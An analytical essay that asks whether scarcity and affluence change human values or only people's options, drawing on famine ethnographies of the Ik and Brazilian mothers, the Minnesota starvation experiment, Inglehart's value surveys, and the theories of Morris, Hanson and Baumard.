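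Some evidence supports the idea that scarcity leads to worry. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis with 111,852 respondents, found that people short of money scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests. But controlling for education reduced this difference by 60 per cent, so much of it may come from schooling rather than present worries.

The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, since habits and expectations can make people either selfish or kind. In experiments described by Kellogg Insight (2014), people who had just written about scarcity kept more money for themselves in one test, but thinking about scarcity made people more generous in another. A better test sets the social expectations in advance. *Scarcity and Cooperation* (2025) did this by randomly assigning people to think about either scarcity or abundance.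 It also randomly assigned them to hear that others cooperated, or ought to cooperate, either a lot or only a little. Scarcity increased cooperation only when the expectations were high.

### What a short experiment can detect

An hour-long experiment can test the effects of changing someone's options, attention or mood, but not the effects of growing up hungry. A large effect from a reminder of scarcity may therefore show nothing about lasting values. Finding no effect, as with the coffee farmers, does not show that poverty has no influence on values either.

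Experiments can test whether scarcity has effects that outlast it by varying when it occurs. In *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*, Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues asked Colombian farmers to take turns drawing water from an imaginary canal, with those upstream choosing first. Some groups had 20 units of water per round, then 60, then 100, and others had these amounts in reverse order. How generously people treated those downstream depended on the order, so the amount of water available in a given round cannot be the whole explanation. But the earlier scarcity had lasted only a few rounds and had only just ended, so the experiment cannot distinguish a new value from a passing mood.

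Bartoš (2015), in *Seasonal scarcity and sharing norms*, tested the same Afghan subsistence farmers twice, in the lean season and six months later, after the harvest. They shared about as much money both times, and largely the same individuals were generous in both seasons. This suggests that the game measured a fairly lasting disposition and that a few months of scarcity did not change it. In the lean season, however, the farmers punished people less for refusing to share. Punishing someone in such games usually costs money, which is harder to spare when food is short, and Civai and colleagues add that farmers who may soon need leniency have a reason to show it. Either explanation could account for hungry farmers being more forgiving without any change in their view of what is fair.

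## Communities and volunteers in extreme want

Afghan farmers remained as generous in the lean season as before it, but the season lasted only a few months and they could expect a harvest afterwards. Famine and lifelong destitution are much harsher, and most of the evidence about them comes from a few outsiders who happened to be there. But conditions later improved for the Ik of Uganda, for mothers in a Brazilian shantytown and for a group of American volunteers who agreed to go hungry, so we can ask whether their conduct changed back.

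### The Ik of Uganda

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik, a small ethnic group in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, in the mid-1960s. The government had closed their main hunting ground to make a national park, and drought had ruined their crops. In *The Mountain People*, Turnbull (1972) called the Ik "as unfriendly, uncharitable, inhospitable and generally mean as any people can be". He wrote that parents put their children out of the house at age three, and that people took food from the mouths of the old. He concluded that kindness and generosity are "luxuries we can afford in times of plenty" rather than basic human qualities.

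People may still want a luxury they can't afford, so this remark is compatible with fixed values. But Turnbull thought that selfishness had become part of Ik culture and would outlast the famine. When the government sent relief food to the nearest town, the stronger Ik were supposed to carry some home to relatives too weak to walk. The stronger Ik ate it on the way, even to the point of vomiting, according to Ill-Advised (2006), a book blog that summarises Turnbull's account with page references. The Human Journey, a website on human history, adds that Turnbull went back after the rains returned and found that the Ik were still selfish and had neglected some of their crops. He was so pessimistic that he proposed rounding them up and resettling them far apart in groups of about ten.

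Both observations have explanations that require no change in values. People who have watched their relatives starve have good reason to eat food as soon as they get it. As for the failure to recover after the rains, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, point out that sharing with people in need resembles what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which cooperating is beneficial only if the other person cooperates too. If every family expects its neighbours to keep their grain, no family gains by sharing first, even if they would all rather live as they used to. At least one of the Ik apparently did prefer the old life. When Turnbull and a colleague helped the widow of the last ritual priest, she wept because it reminded her of a time when people had been kind.

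It is also unclear how much of Turnbull's account was true. The linguist Bernd Heine worked among the Ik in early 1983 and later published a rebuttal. Heine (1985) reported that Pirre, where Turnbull did most of his research, had at times housed more outsiders than Ik, and that some of Turnbull's informants on Ik life were Diding'a, another people. He also found evidence that the Ik had always been farmers, whereas Turnbull had described them as hunters forced into farming. The Ik he met were so unlike those Turnbull described that he sometimes felt he was dealing with a different people.

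Heine stayed for only two months, mainly to study the language, and he could not have seen how the Ik behaved in the 1960s. But he arrived about two years after another famine, so if famine had made the Ik permanently heartless, he should have noticed.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, reviewing a biography of Turnbull in The New York Review of Books in 2000, found signs of exaggeration in Turnbull's own book. Turnbull treated every kind person as an exception and described thoughts that nobody could have told him. Appiah also recalled an episode that counts against Turnbull's conclusion. An elderly widow called Nangoli grieved openly for her husband, left Pirre and settled with her relatives near a stream across the border in Sudan. When Turnbull visited them, they came home from hunting, welcomed him and shared their meat and berries. This suggests that the Ik could be generous once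 they had enough to eat, although the families who left may have been kinder to begin with.

Turnbull had described the Ik very differently in an earlier chapter for American schools, calling them a great family people who helped each other because they liked to. A 1976 document from Bitef, a theatre festival in Belgrade, quotes this chapter and a footnote in which Turnbull tried to reconcile it with the book. He explained that he had been trying to reconstruct an average year, and that he might never have known this side of the Ik if he had arrived after the famine had truly set in. "I believe both accounts to be accurate," he wrote. If both are, the Ik went from generous to ruthless within a couple of years, which is easier to explain by a loss of food than by a change in culture.

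Between 2016 and 2018, Townsend and colleagues tested the Ik's generosity. They gave each of 120 adults 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, in twenty coins, and asked them to decide how much to give to an anonymous member of the community. Thirty people played this plain version and gave away 23 per cent on average. In 17 comparable studies from other societies, people gave an average of 35 per cent.

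The researchers concluded that the Ik are about as generous as anyone else because their average gift fell within the range expected for a new study of this kind, 19 to 52 per cent. This is a weak test, since a people who gave only 20 per cent, little more than half the usual amount, would also have passed. The Ik average across all versions of the game was about 30 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in a larger set of mostly Western experiments. But three of the four versions included reminders of reasons to give, and the most common gift was still nothing.

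These reminders came from Ik culture. In one version the recipient was somebody in need, in keeping with the Ik saying that it is good to share. In another, the researchers first asked about earth spirits that many Ik believe punish people who don't share. Neither reminder had a clear effect alone, but people who received both gave significantly more than those who played the plain version. A selfish culture would be unlikely to have such a saying or belief. Townsend, who lived with the Ik for a year, also saw households share food, clothing and money daily. The Ik told her that they share more in the yearly hunger season.

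Nobody played these games with the Ik in 1966, so the results cannot show how far generosity fell during the famine. The players' average age was 34, so a typical player was born some 16 years after the famine Turnbull saw. Their gifts are good evidence that the community has norms of sharing fifty years later, but weak evidence about what hunger did to the people who lived through it. Older players did not give less than younger ones, which is slight evidence against a lasting loss of generosity, but few of the 120 players can have been adults in 1966.

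Writing in Anthropology News in 2021, Townsend, Aktipis and Lee Cronk compare sharing to insurance, which may explain why people who share more in a lean season stop sharing in a famine. If each household loses its crop one year in four and the losses are independent, a household in trouble will find that its partner can help three times out of four. If the same drought always ruins both crops, the partner can never help and the arrangement is worthless. They report that mutual aid among the Maasai of East Africa collapsed in a similar way in the late nineteenth century, when droughts and epidemics brought starvation and warfare, and that it returned once conditions improved.

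The anthropologist Robert Dirks compared many famines and found that people may share more during an initial period of alarm, but that prolonged starvation slows the body and people save their energy for finding food. Townsend and colleagues used his work to argue that the Ik had lost the physical capacity to cooperate. Exhaustion might explain why people stopped visiting the sick, but taking food from an old man also requires effort. The shortage of food seems to explain that better.

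### Mothers on the Alto do Cruzeiro

The Ik famine lasted a few years, but extreme poverty had lasted for generations on the Alto do Cruzeiro, a hillside shantytown in the sugar country of north-eastern Brazil. Nancy Scheper-Hughes first went there in 1964 as a health worker and was disturbed that mothers did not seem to grieve when their babies died. She returned as an anthropologist in 1982 to find out why.

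The women Scheper-Hughes (1992) sampled in northeastern Brazil had on average 9.5 pregnancies, eight births and 3.5 infant deaths. In *Death without Weeping*, she argued that mothers there held back their love until a baby showed it was likely to live. They also gave less food, water and care to babies who seemed too weak, and so hastened their deaths. As a health worker, Scheper-Hughes had found it easy to save babies from dehydration with sugar, salt and water, but much harder to persuade mothers to help save children they considered doomed.

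In New Internationalist (1994), Scheper-Hughes looked for a middle ground between the view that mothers bond automatically with every baby and the view that very poor mothers do not love their babies at all. By her account, Alto mothers came to love their surviving children intensely and cried hardest over those who had nearly died and then recovered.

A crude calculation shows how a mother could act like this without caring less about children. Suppose early attachment to a baby has a value to her of 10 if the baby lives and −20 if it dies, because of her grief. In some years about 40 per cent of the babies born on the Alto died. With a 60 per cent chance of survival, the expected value of early attachment is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she does better to wait. With a 97.5 per cent chance, it is 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 20 = 9.25, and she has no reason to wait. Nobody decides whether to love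 a baby by doing this sum, but a custom of waiting could protect mothers in the same way.

The calculation leaves out how caring for a sick baby affects the rest of the family. When food and clean water are short, feeding one child may leave another without, so a mother may neglect the weakest baby to try to keep the others alive. Even so, a mother who has held back from a baby does care less about that baby for the time being. If her love grows once the child is stronger, this is closer to a state-dependent preference than to a lasting change in what she values.

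Other anthropologists doubted that the neglect was real. In 1988 Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun argued that poor mothers in north-eastern Brazil tried hard to get help for sick babies, and that what looked like neglect was often a failure to obtain care. They also thought a mother might hide her grief for religious reasons. In local folk Catholicism, a dead baby becomes an angel, and its mother's tears can wet its wings and keep it from flying to heaven. If so, poverty and religion changed how mothers expressed grief without changing how much they felt.

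*Cumbered Cries* (2015) supports this criticism with 316 interviews about child death from the neighbouring state of Ceará. They include the stories of 58 mothers who had lost a child in the year before the interview, between 1979 and 1989, and researchers spoke to 13 of them again in 2011. The study concludes that a tendency to neglect across the whole community "never existed", but these interviews can't support so strong a claim. They took place outside the Alto, and a mother who had let a baby die would have good reason to hide it from an interviewer. Scheper-Hughes's evidence is limited too, because she had to infer what mothers felt from how they behaved, in a culture where they may have been taught not to cry.

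*Cumbered Cries* also relays the point that depression or shock would probably affect how a mother treated all her children, but even on Scheper-Hughes's account these mothers cared well for some of them. This also counts against a general loss of concern for other people, which ought to have affected how they treated the strong babies as well as the weak ones.

In *No More Angel-Babies on the Alto*, Scheper-Hughes (2013) reports that when she looked through the town's death records in 2001, she found far fewer children in them than before.

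| Timbaúba | 1960s | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 110 | 35 | 25 |

By 2001 women were having about three children each. Those she interviewed at a new government clinic mostly wanted two and expected them to live. She found that mothers became attached to their babies at birth, rather than waiting a year or more, as they once had. She credited several changes, including clean piped water, visiting health workers, food aid, payments to poor mothers who kept their children in school, and women's literacy.

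This is what one would expect if mothers had always wanted the same thing but lacked the means to get it. When Scheper-Hughes was writing her book, the request she heard most often from mothers was for help in arranging a secret sterilization. Many women therefore wanted fewer children long before they could choose to have fewer.

But she compared different women. The young mothers at the clinic had grown up with better prospects, and they were attending a pregnancy class, which a mother resigned to losing her baby might have skipped. We don't know whether a woman who had buried four babies in the 1970s would have loved a fifth from birth in 2001. Liberation theology, a Catholic movement centred on the poor, had also weakened the idea that God approved of the babies' deaths, and a local priest refused to bless dead infants on their way to the graveyard. Either better water or the new theology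 could have made mothers less resigned.

Perhaps the best candidate for a change in values on the Alto is the admiration for toughness and cunning that Scheper-Hughes described, rather than the mothers' reserve. She wrote that people there preferred a wild toddler to an obedient one and did better by manipulating others than by being kind. They admired toughness and cunning in adults as well as babies, so this may have been a general standard of what makes a good person. She did not report whether the admiration faded as the children began to survive. The gangs and death squads remained, so toughness may still have been useful.

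### The Minnesota starvation experiment

Researchers in Minnesota followed the same people before, during and after a period of hunger, whereas nobody had recorded what the Ik or the Alto mothers were like before their hardship. The physiologist Ancel Keys wanted to know how best to feed the starving people of Europe once the Second World War ended, and 36 young conscientious objectors volunteered for his study. From November 1944 they ate normally for 12 weeks, at about 3,200 calories a day. For the next 24 weeks Keys gave them roughly half as much, mostly potatoes, turnips, bread and macaroni. They then spent 12 weeks on controlled refeeding diets.

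The men lost about a quarter of their weight. Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk list apathy, depression, quarrelsomeness, social withdrawal and "irrational hatred of others" among the effects. In *The Biology of Human Starvation* (1950), Keys and his colleagues reported that the men became preoccupied with food. They talked and dreamed about it, read cookbooks for pleasure, and lost interest in sex and in one another's company. A few secretly broke the diet.

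Most of the men kept to the diet for six months in a city full of food, for the sake of strangers in Europe. Their tempers and interests changed a great deal, but the commitment that brought them to Minnesota seems to have held. Irritability in a starving man is also poor evidence that hunger has made his values more selfish, because it may show only that he has less energy for self-control.

Refeeding restored the men only gradually. Many stayed depressed in the first weeks, when they were eating more but still not enough, and some ate enormous amounts after the controlled diets ended. Leah Kalm and Richard Semba interviewed 18 of them in 2003 and 2004. The men recalled that full recovery had taken from two months to two years, and said they would volunteer again. If well-fed volunteers in a safe country could take two years to recover from six months of hunger, Turnbull's return visit to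 the Ik after one good harvest probably came too soon to show whether they would recover.

An interest in food sometimes lasted longer. Three of the men became chefs after the experiment, and one went into agriculture. If hunger made them want this work, the preference was endogenous, but it is little evidence of how they treated other people. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it is impossible to know how many of them would have changed careers anyway.

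The interviews have limits. They took place almost sixty years later, with the half of the group who were still alive and willing to talk, and men tend to remember a sacrifice of their youth with some pride. The experiment was also much gentler than a famine. The men knew when it would end, doctors monitored them, and none had to choose between feeding himself and feeding his child. Hunger made them withdrawn and bad-tempered, but they did not abandon anyone. If the starving Ik did abandon their relatives, having to choose whom to feed is a likelier cause than hunger alone.

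## Surveys across countries and the long historical record

The famine studies covered small groups over a few years. Evidence on whether lasting security changes what whole societies want comes from opinion surveys and history. Because national wealth isn't assigned at random, this evidence is weaker on causes than the lottery studies, but it covers much larger differences in wealth and much longer periods.

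### Inglehart's two hypotheses

*The Silent Revolution in Europe* (Inglehart, 1971) suggested that West Europeans' priorities were changing from one generation to the next. After 35 years of surveys, *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) explained this change with two hypotheses.

The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most pressing needs. Almost everyone wants freedom, but people who might go hungry put food and safety first. Inglehart compared this to diminishing marginal utility. Suppose a woman's utility is the logarithm of her security S plus the logarithm of her freedom F, so that a little more security is worth 1/S to her and a little more freedom is worth 1/F. If S is 1 and F is 2, extra security is worth twice as much to her as extra freedom, and she tells an interviewer that the government should keep order. If S rises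 to 4 and F stays at 2, extra freedom is worth twice as much as extra security, and she asks for free speech, even though her utility function hasn't changed.

Under the socialisation hypothesis, basic values form in youth and then change little. The same is true under the impressionable-years hypothesis, though Inglehart put the formative years before adulthood. Unlike the first hypothesis, the socialisation hypothesis includes the claim that circumstances form values.

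The two predict different patterns. Inglehart also had to consider a third possibility, that people become more concerned with money and order as they age.

| What attitudes depend on | One generation followed for decades | Young and old in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| The economy now | Moves with the economy | Much alike |
| Security in youth | Stays level | Differ if they grew up in different conditions |
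| Age | Grows steadily more materialist | Always differ |

Interviewers asked people to choose the most important goals for their country. Inglehart called them materialist if they chose goals such as fighting rising prices and maintaining order, and post-materialist if they chose goals such as free speech and more say in government. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among those aged 18 to 25, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

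### Following generations for 35 years

Later surveys showed that these generations did not become more materialist as they aged. Their scores dipped when inflation was high and then recovered, and most ended slightly more post-materialist than they had begun. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the six countries in the early 1970s, but as older people died and younger ones replaced them, post-materialists moved slightly ahead by 2006.

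Inglehart thought that following generations in this way was the only conclusive test, but a generation's scores can stay level even if its members' youth has no effect on their values. Suppose that each year of ageing makes people one point more materialist, while rising prosperity makes everyone one point less materialist each year. The two changes cancel out, so every generation stays level. At any given time the young are less materialist than the old, and society as a whole becomes one point less materialist each year, which is roughly the pattern the surveys found.

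The 2006 results count against the idea that ageing makes people materialist. The four generations born between 1946 and 1985 had almost the same score, although their ages ranged from about 21 to 60. If ageing had that effect, the youngest should have been much less materialist than the oldest, unless something in their youth had offset the difference. Inglehart thought the scores were similar because economic security had stopped rising in Western Europe, so the youngest adults had grown up no more secure than the generation before them.

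Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, tested the theory with surveys from eight West European countries between 1973 and 1984. They compared the influence of education with that of economic conditions in a person's youth and at the time of the interview. Education and current conditions had significant effects, but conditions in youth did not. Education also explained why younger people scored higher on postmaterialism.

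Despite this result, a prosperous youth may still influence values. Richer countries keep more children in school, so Duch and Taylor removed one way prosperity could affect values when they held education constant. But if the effect comes through schooling, young people may be learning their values from teachers and classmates rather than from the experience of security that Inglehart emphasised.

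Researchers also doubted the survey questions. A Dutch study that interviewed the same people over five years found that many changed their answers, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of lasting values. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt found that rising unemployment could make people look more post-materialist. The short version of the survey listed rising prices as a concern but not unemployment, so someone worried about her job might choose free speech because no option matched her concern. Inglehart and Paul Abramson disputed this, but Duch and Taylor noted that even their results showed the link with unemployment in some countries.

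Russia may be the best evidence that adults respond to current conditions. Surveys around 1990 found surprisingly many post-materialists in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, although people there had grown up much poorer than West Europeans. Inglehart replied that they had grown up secure, with steady jobs, low rents and free medical care. Duch and Taylor objected that he could explain away any poor country this way. Measuring security separately from income could test his reply.

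But in the figures Inglehart published in 2008, Russian materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 28 to 1. A new generation would have replaced less than a third of adults between the surveys. If the surveys are comparable, many Russians who had grown up with secure jobs must have changed their priorities as adults, after the Soviet economy collapsed. The scarcity hypothesis easily explains this without any change in their values.

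Studies of West European surveys over a longer period also found that adults within each generation gradually became more post-materialist as their countries grew richer. Conditions in youth still seem to matter, as they did in the recession studies, but Inglehart probably underestimated how much adults change.

### Welzel and the freedom of other people

Whether someone chooses price stability or free speech is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger. Inglehart later linked insecurity to hostility towards outsiders. He argued that fear of strangers is realistic when another tribe arrives on land that yields barely enough food for the tribe already there. This is again an explanation by options, since both tribes might have welcomed strangers if there had been enough food for everyone.

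Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, broadened the theory in his 2013 book *Freedom Rising*. He used survey questions on subjects such as women's equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality to measure emancipative values, his term for support for free choice and equal opportunities. He argues that freedoms are useful only to people with the means to use them. The right to publish a newspaper, for example, is of little use to someone who cannot read. As people gain money, education and contacts, more freedoms become useful to them, so they come to value them.

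Answers to some of Welzel's questions are harder to explain by fixed values than answers to Inglehart's. A woman who ranks order above free speech may only be saying which she lacks more. But if she says homosexuality is never justifiable, and people like her who grew up secure say it can be, a shortage of food or money does not obviously explain how people with the same values could differ. Approving would not require her to give up any security. She may believe something they don't, for example that God punishes tolerant nations, but otherwise her disapproval looks like a value.

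### Whether values change before wealth does

Wealth might make countries more tolerant, or tolerance might help them grow rich. Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson tried to find out which in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (2018). Because nobody had surveyed most countries in the 1920s, they grouped people in recent surveys by date of birth and used the answers of older generations to reconstruct earlier values. This gave them a hundred-year record for each country to compare with its economic growth.

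"Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century" found that religion became less important before economies developed. Tolerance for individual rights predicted growth even better than the decline of religion did. Both results held after accounting for education and the cultural history that some countries share.

If this is right, twentieth-century wealth cannot be the main reason for the earlier changes in values. But the method assumes something close to Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis, because it treats an old person's answers today as evidence of what her generation valued long ago. If some generations changed more than others in adulthood, the reconstructed record is wrong. The order of events also depends on the age at which values are assumed to form. Moving that age from 20 to 10 makes each change appear ten years earlier.

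Income is also only a rough measure of security. Suppose clean water arrives in a country in 1920 and factories in 1950. Parents who no longer expect to bury their children may become less religious in the 1930s, twenty years before the economy grows. A study that measured material circumstances only by economic output would miss that they had improved before religion declined.

### Whether countries are becoming more alike

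Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, based on answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. If security produces tolerance, countries might instead be expected to become more alike as poor ones grow richer.

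Wealth still mattered, since countries with similar incomes per person tended to hold similar values throughout the period. But over time, neighbouring countries became more alike, and distance better predicted differences in values. Similarly, Welzel found that a country's cultural region accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in democracy between countries, and that this share had changed little in 120 years. People seem to take their values partly from those around them, as the work on cultural transmission suggests.

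The growing gap is consistent with Inglehart's theory. If values change only when a generation that grew up secure reaches adulthood, a country that became secure in 1960 could pull ahead of one that became secure in 2000 for decades before the second began to catch up. But the gap refutes the simpler idea that economic growth quickly gives every country the same values.

Another weakness of comparisons between countries is that 76 countries provide far fewer than 76 independent tests. Sweden, Norway and Denmark are all rich and tolerant, but also share a religious history and watch one another closely. If one of them became tolerant for reasons unrelated to wealth and the others copied it, the data would seem to contain three cases of wealth producing tolerance.

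A better test would compare siblings who moved from a poor country to a rich one at different ages, say 8 and 28. They would have the same parents and, by middle age, might have similar incomes. If the younger sibling was still much more tolerant after both had lived in the new country for 40 years, that would be evidence that the formative years mattered. It would not separate the effect of growing up with money from the effect of growing up among tolerant classmates.

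### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

In 1982 the archaeologist Ian Morris was working in a Greek village when an old farmer rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. Someone asked why she was not riding. Kasabov's review, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, quotes the farmer as answering that she did not have a donkey. Morris was struck that the arrangement seemed natural to the farmer, though it would have looked selfish in Birmingham.

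In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) argued that such differences come from how a society gets its energy. In his account, all people share some basic concerns, such as fairness and avoiding harm, but each way of getting energy rewards a different interpretation of them.

| Society | Energy per person per day | Attitude to hierarchy | Attitude to violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 4,000–5,000 kcal | Mostly hostile | Quite tolerant |
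| Farmers | 10,000–30,000 kcal | Accepting | Less tolerant |
| Fossil-fuel users | Up to 230,000 kcal | Hostile in politics and between the sexes, fairly tolerant of unequal wealth | Very intolerant |

Farming on a large scale needs many workers and a division of labour, so villages that accepted rank and obedience grew larger and raised bigger armies. Industry needs people to move freely between jobs and use their talents, so societies that treated their members more equally did better. In Morris's view, societies that moved towards hierarchy gained an advantage and spread, but farming did not force anyone to accept a king.

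Such a process can change the values of a region without changing anybody's mind. Suppose people in one village in a hundred value obedience, and these villages grow 5 per cent faster than the rest in each generation. If children always copy their parents, the obedient villages will hold half the population after about 94 generations, or some 2,400 years. Scarcity would then have shaped the region's values by affecting which villages grew faster, without poverty making any individual more obedient.

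But Morris also wrote that values are traits people "adjust to maximize their effectiveness", and his own example is weak. As graduate students in Kenya, he and a companion were determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with servants, but they could not manage alone and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, objects that Kenya and England belong to the same world economy, so Morris had not entered an earlier age. A simpler objection is that he had different options in Kenya, since in England his water came from a tap. He would have changed his values only if he had returned home more willing to have other people carry his belongings.

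The same difficulty applies to violence, the part of Morris's evidence most relevant to how people treat harm. By rough estimates, about 10 per cent of foragers died by violence, compared with 5 per cent of people in farming societies and 1 or 2 per cent in the twentieth century, including wars. A man with no police or courts to protect him may have to look dangerous to stay safe, even if he dislikes killing, as may a man in a rough district today.

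Beliefs about hierarchy are hard to establish for a different reason. Most farmers before modern times could not write, so historians know them mainly through archaeology, the writings of their rulers and the work of twentieth-century anthropologists. Anthropologists often found that peasants thought knowing one's place was part of being a good person. Even rebels often blamed wicked nobles and praised the king. This suggests sincere belief, although rebels also had good reason to praise the king if they hoped to survive. The Humanist's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* proposes that people have always wanted much the same things and only profess whatever suits their position. Testing this would require giving people in different positions the same options, which is impossible for people who are no longer alive.

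Other critics doubted that energy is the cause. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) pointed out that Morris left out herding peoples, who valued toughness and honour and became the ruling class of many farming societies. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice developed fairly modern values long before anyone burned much coal. Morris attributed this to the extra energy that trade brought in, but Ranalli thought it more likely that trade itself rewarded initiative, free thinking and law. The Humanist adds that Norway and Russia have both grown rich on fossil fuels but have very different governments.

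### Hanson's return to forager values

The economist Robin Hanson accepts Morris's explanation for farmers but not for modern people. In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (2015), he argues that industrial society has existed for less than a dozen generations, which is too short for much selection. In the village example, a trait that starts at 1 per cent with the same 5 per cent advantage is still below 2 per cent after twelve generations, which supports his argument.

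Hanson himself argues that the way human values depend on wealth is built into everyone. Foragers lived as people naturally like to live, with little hierarchy and much talk. Farming required obedience, self-denial and conformity, which people enforced through fear and religion. Now that people are rich, they feel safe enough to return to the foragers' way of life. On this view, the values underlying all three ways of life have hardly changed, and wealth has only made them easier to act on.

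This theory is definite enough to test. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson predicted that if people keep getting richer, they will move further towards forager ways, with less war, less cruelty to people and animals, and looser sexual rules. He also expects them to move back if incomes fall. His example is a future economy of brain emulations, computer copies of human minds that compete for work until they earn barely enough to keep running. He thinks the stoicism and self-sacrifice of farmers would suit these emulations better than forager ways.

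In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson (2026) asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each change as towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes they could classify, 89 per cent in the last hundred years were towards forager ways, compared with 59 and 65 per cent in the two previous centuries and 37 per cent from 1400 to 1726. This matches the growth of wealth, but it is weak evidence. The same models both chose and classified the changes, and they may have learned from their training data that modern life resembles foraging in these ways. A better test would have historians who did not know the theory classify a list compiled by someone else.

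Inglehart's surveys also count against Hanson. He thinks the same people change their values as they grow richer, but in those surveys each generation changed only a little, and most of the shift came from the young replacing the old. If wealth merely frees people to do what they always wanted, it is puzzling that old Europeans did not use that freedom more. The later evidence of change within generations helps his case, but if he is right, when people grew up should not matter as much as it seems to.

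The other problem for Hanson's theory is violence. If Morris is right, foragers tolerated violence more than farmers did, and modern people tolerate it least. In that case, growing intolerance of cruelty is not a return to forager values, even if greater equality is. Perhaps foragers disliked violence but had no police to prevent it, and wealth and strong states have let modern people act on the same dislike. That would save the theory, but it would also mean that foragers' behavior is a poor guide to their values.

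### Affluence and moral outlooks

The psychologist Nicolas Baumard thinks that affluence changes people more deeply. In *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution* (2018), he argues that the English of the eighteenth century were richer than any earlier population, and that this made them more patient, optimistic and trusting, less materialistic, and therefore more likely to invent things. If so, wealth and values may have reinforced each other, and Ruck's team may have observed the process when it was already under way.

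Baumard relies on life history theory, a branch of biology that studies how organisms divide their effort between present needs and the future. Taking what is available now is the better strategy when life is short and food uncertain, while investing and building a good reputation works better when life is long. He believes the human brain evolved to adjust to these conditions.

However, people can become more patient without changing their values. A farmer with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year has about a 12 per cent chance of being alive in twenty years, while one with a 98 per cent chance has about a 67 per cent chance. The second has much more reason to plant an orchard, even if both care equally about the future. The carry-over test would be whether people who grew up in danger remain impatient when they are safe and know it.

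In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions* (2015), Baumard, Morris and two co-authors applied the idea to ancient religion. Between about 500 and 300 BCE, thinkers in China, India and the eastern Mediterranean began to teach self-discipline and concern for more than worldly success, in traditions that include Buddhism, Daoism and Stoicism. Energy use per person had risen sharply in all three regions just beforehand, and it predicted the timing of these teachings better than population or state size did.

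Three regions are very few cases, though, and literacy and cities were growing in them at the same time. The surviving texts also come from a small educated minority. A prince who renounces luxury may have changed his values, or he may have found that luxury no longer impresses anyone. The result fits awkwardly with Hanson's theory, which predicts that rich people will relax, because these newly affluent societies produced movements for stricter self-control.

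### Whether scarcity makes people trust or coerce

Many of these theories assume that security makes people gentler. One argument is that a poor group may not survive a mistake. If a careless herdsman could lose the food that forty people depend on, the others have good reason to force him to obey. A rich group can risk trusting him, and it gains from his cooperation if he proves reliable.

The opposite argument is that scarcity builds trust and surplus makes coercion possible. Foragers share food and care for the sick because anyone may need help next, and they learn during shortages whom they can trust. Chiefs, slaves and large wars appear where there is a surplus to control. Peoples who fished and gathered on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves because huge salmon runs gave them food they could dry, store and defend.

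The salmon fishers did not farm, so farming cannot explain their hierarchy. Hierarchy seems to depend on whether a few people can seize the surplus and whether the others can leave. As Ranalli notes, foragers who resent a bully can camp elsewhere, while farmers have to stay with their fields. A society can therefore become richer and harsher at the same time if its wealth is easy to seize. Most of the survey research uses a country's average income, which does not measure how easily wealth can be seized.

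Both arguments can be right about different degrees of scarcity, as the contrast between the Ik's lean seasons and their famine suggests. Both could also hold without any change in values, since whether people trust a neighbour or enslave him may depend on what they can gain.

### Korsgaard's reply to Morris

Morris summarised history by saying that "each age gets the thought it needs". In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply printed in Morris's book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished positive values, which a society actually holds, from real moral values, which it ought to hold. Morris denied that real moral values exist. He recognised only the concerns that evolution gave all human beings and the forms those concerns take in each age.

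Korsgaard is right that the values people hold tell us little about the values they should hold. If farming states that kept slaves defeated those that did not, that would explain why so many farmers accepted slavery, but would not be a reason to think it acceptable. Ranalli makes a similar point about Morris's claim that people choosing a farming society without knowing their place in it should choose a hierarchical one. A society like ancient Rome may last for centuries, but a person who might be born a slave there would have good reason to prefer a weaker and more equal community.

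People inside these societies also used the distinction. Peasants who rebelled often claimed that their king had broken his duty to protect them. They were judging their rulers by a standard they thought rulers ought to meet, and their complaint made sense only if accepted practice could be called wrong. Morris could reply that they were appealing to another value their society held, which is true of most rebels. That reply is less convincing for the few who denied that anyone had the right to rule them, since hardly anyone around them agreed.

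None of this proves that real moral values exist. In 1992 lectures published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Korsgaard considered Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion that politicians invented virtue to control people. She observed that something can be invented and still be real. Moral standards might exist because people believe in them and act accordingly. But then the farmers' belief in slavery would create a real moral standard, just as the modern belief in equality does. She thought a moral theory also had to give people a reason to act morally, and explaining how a belief helped our ancestors survive does not do that.

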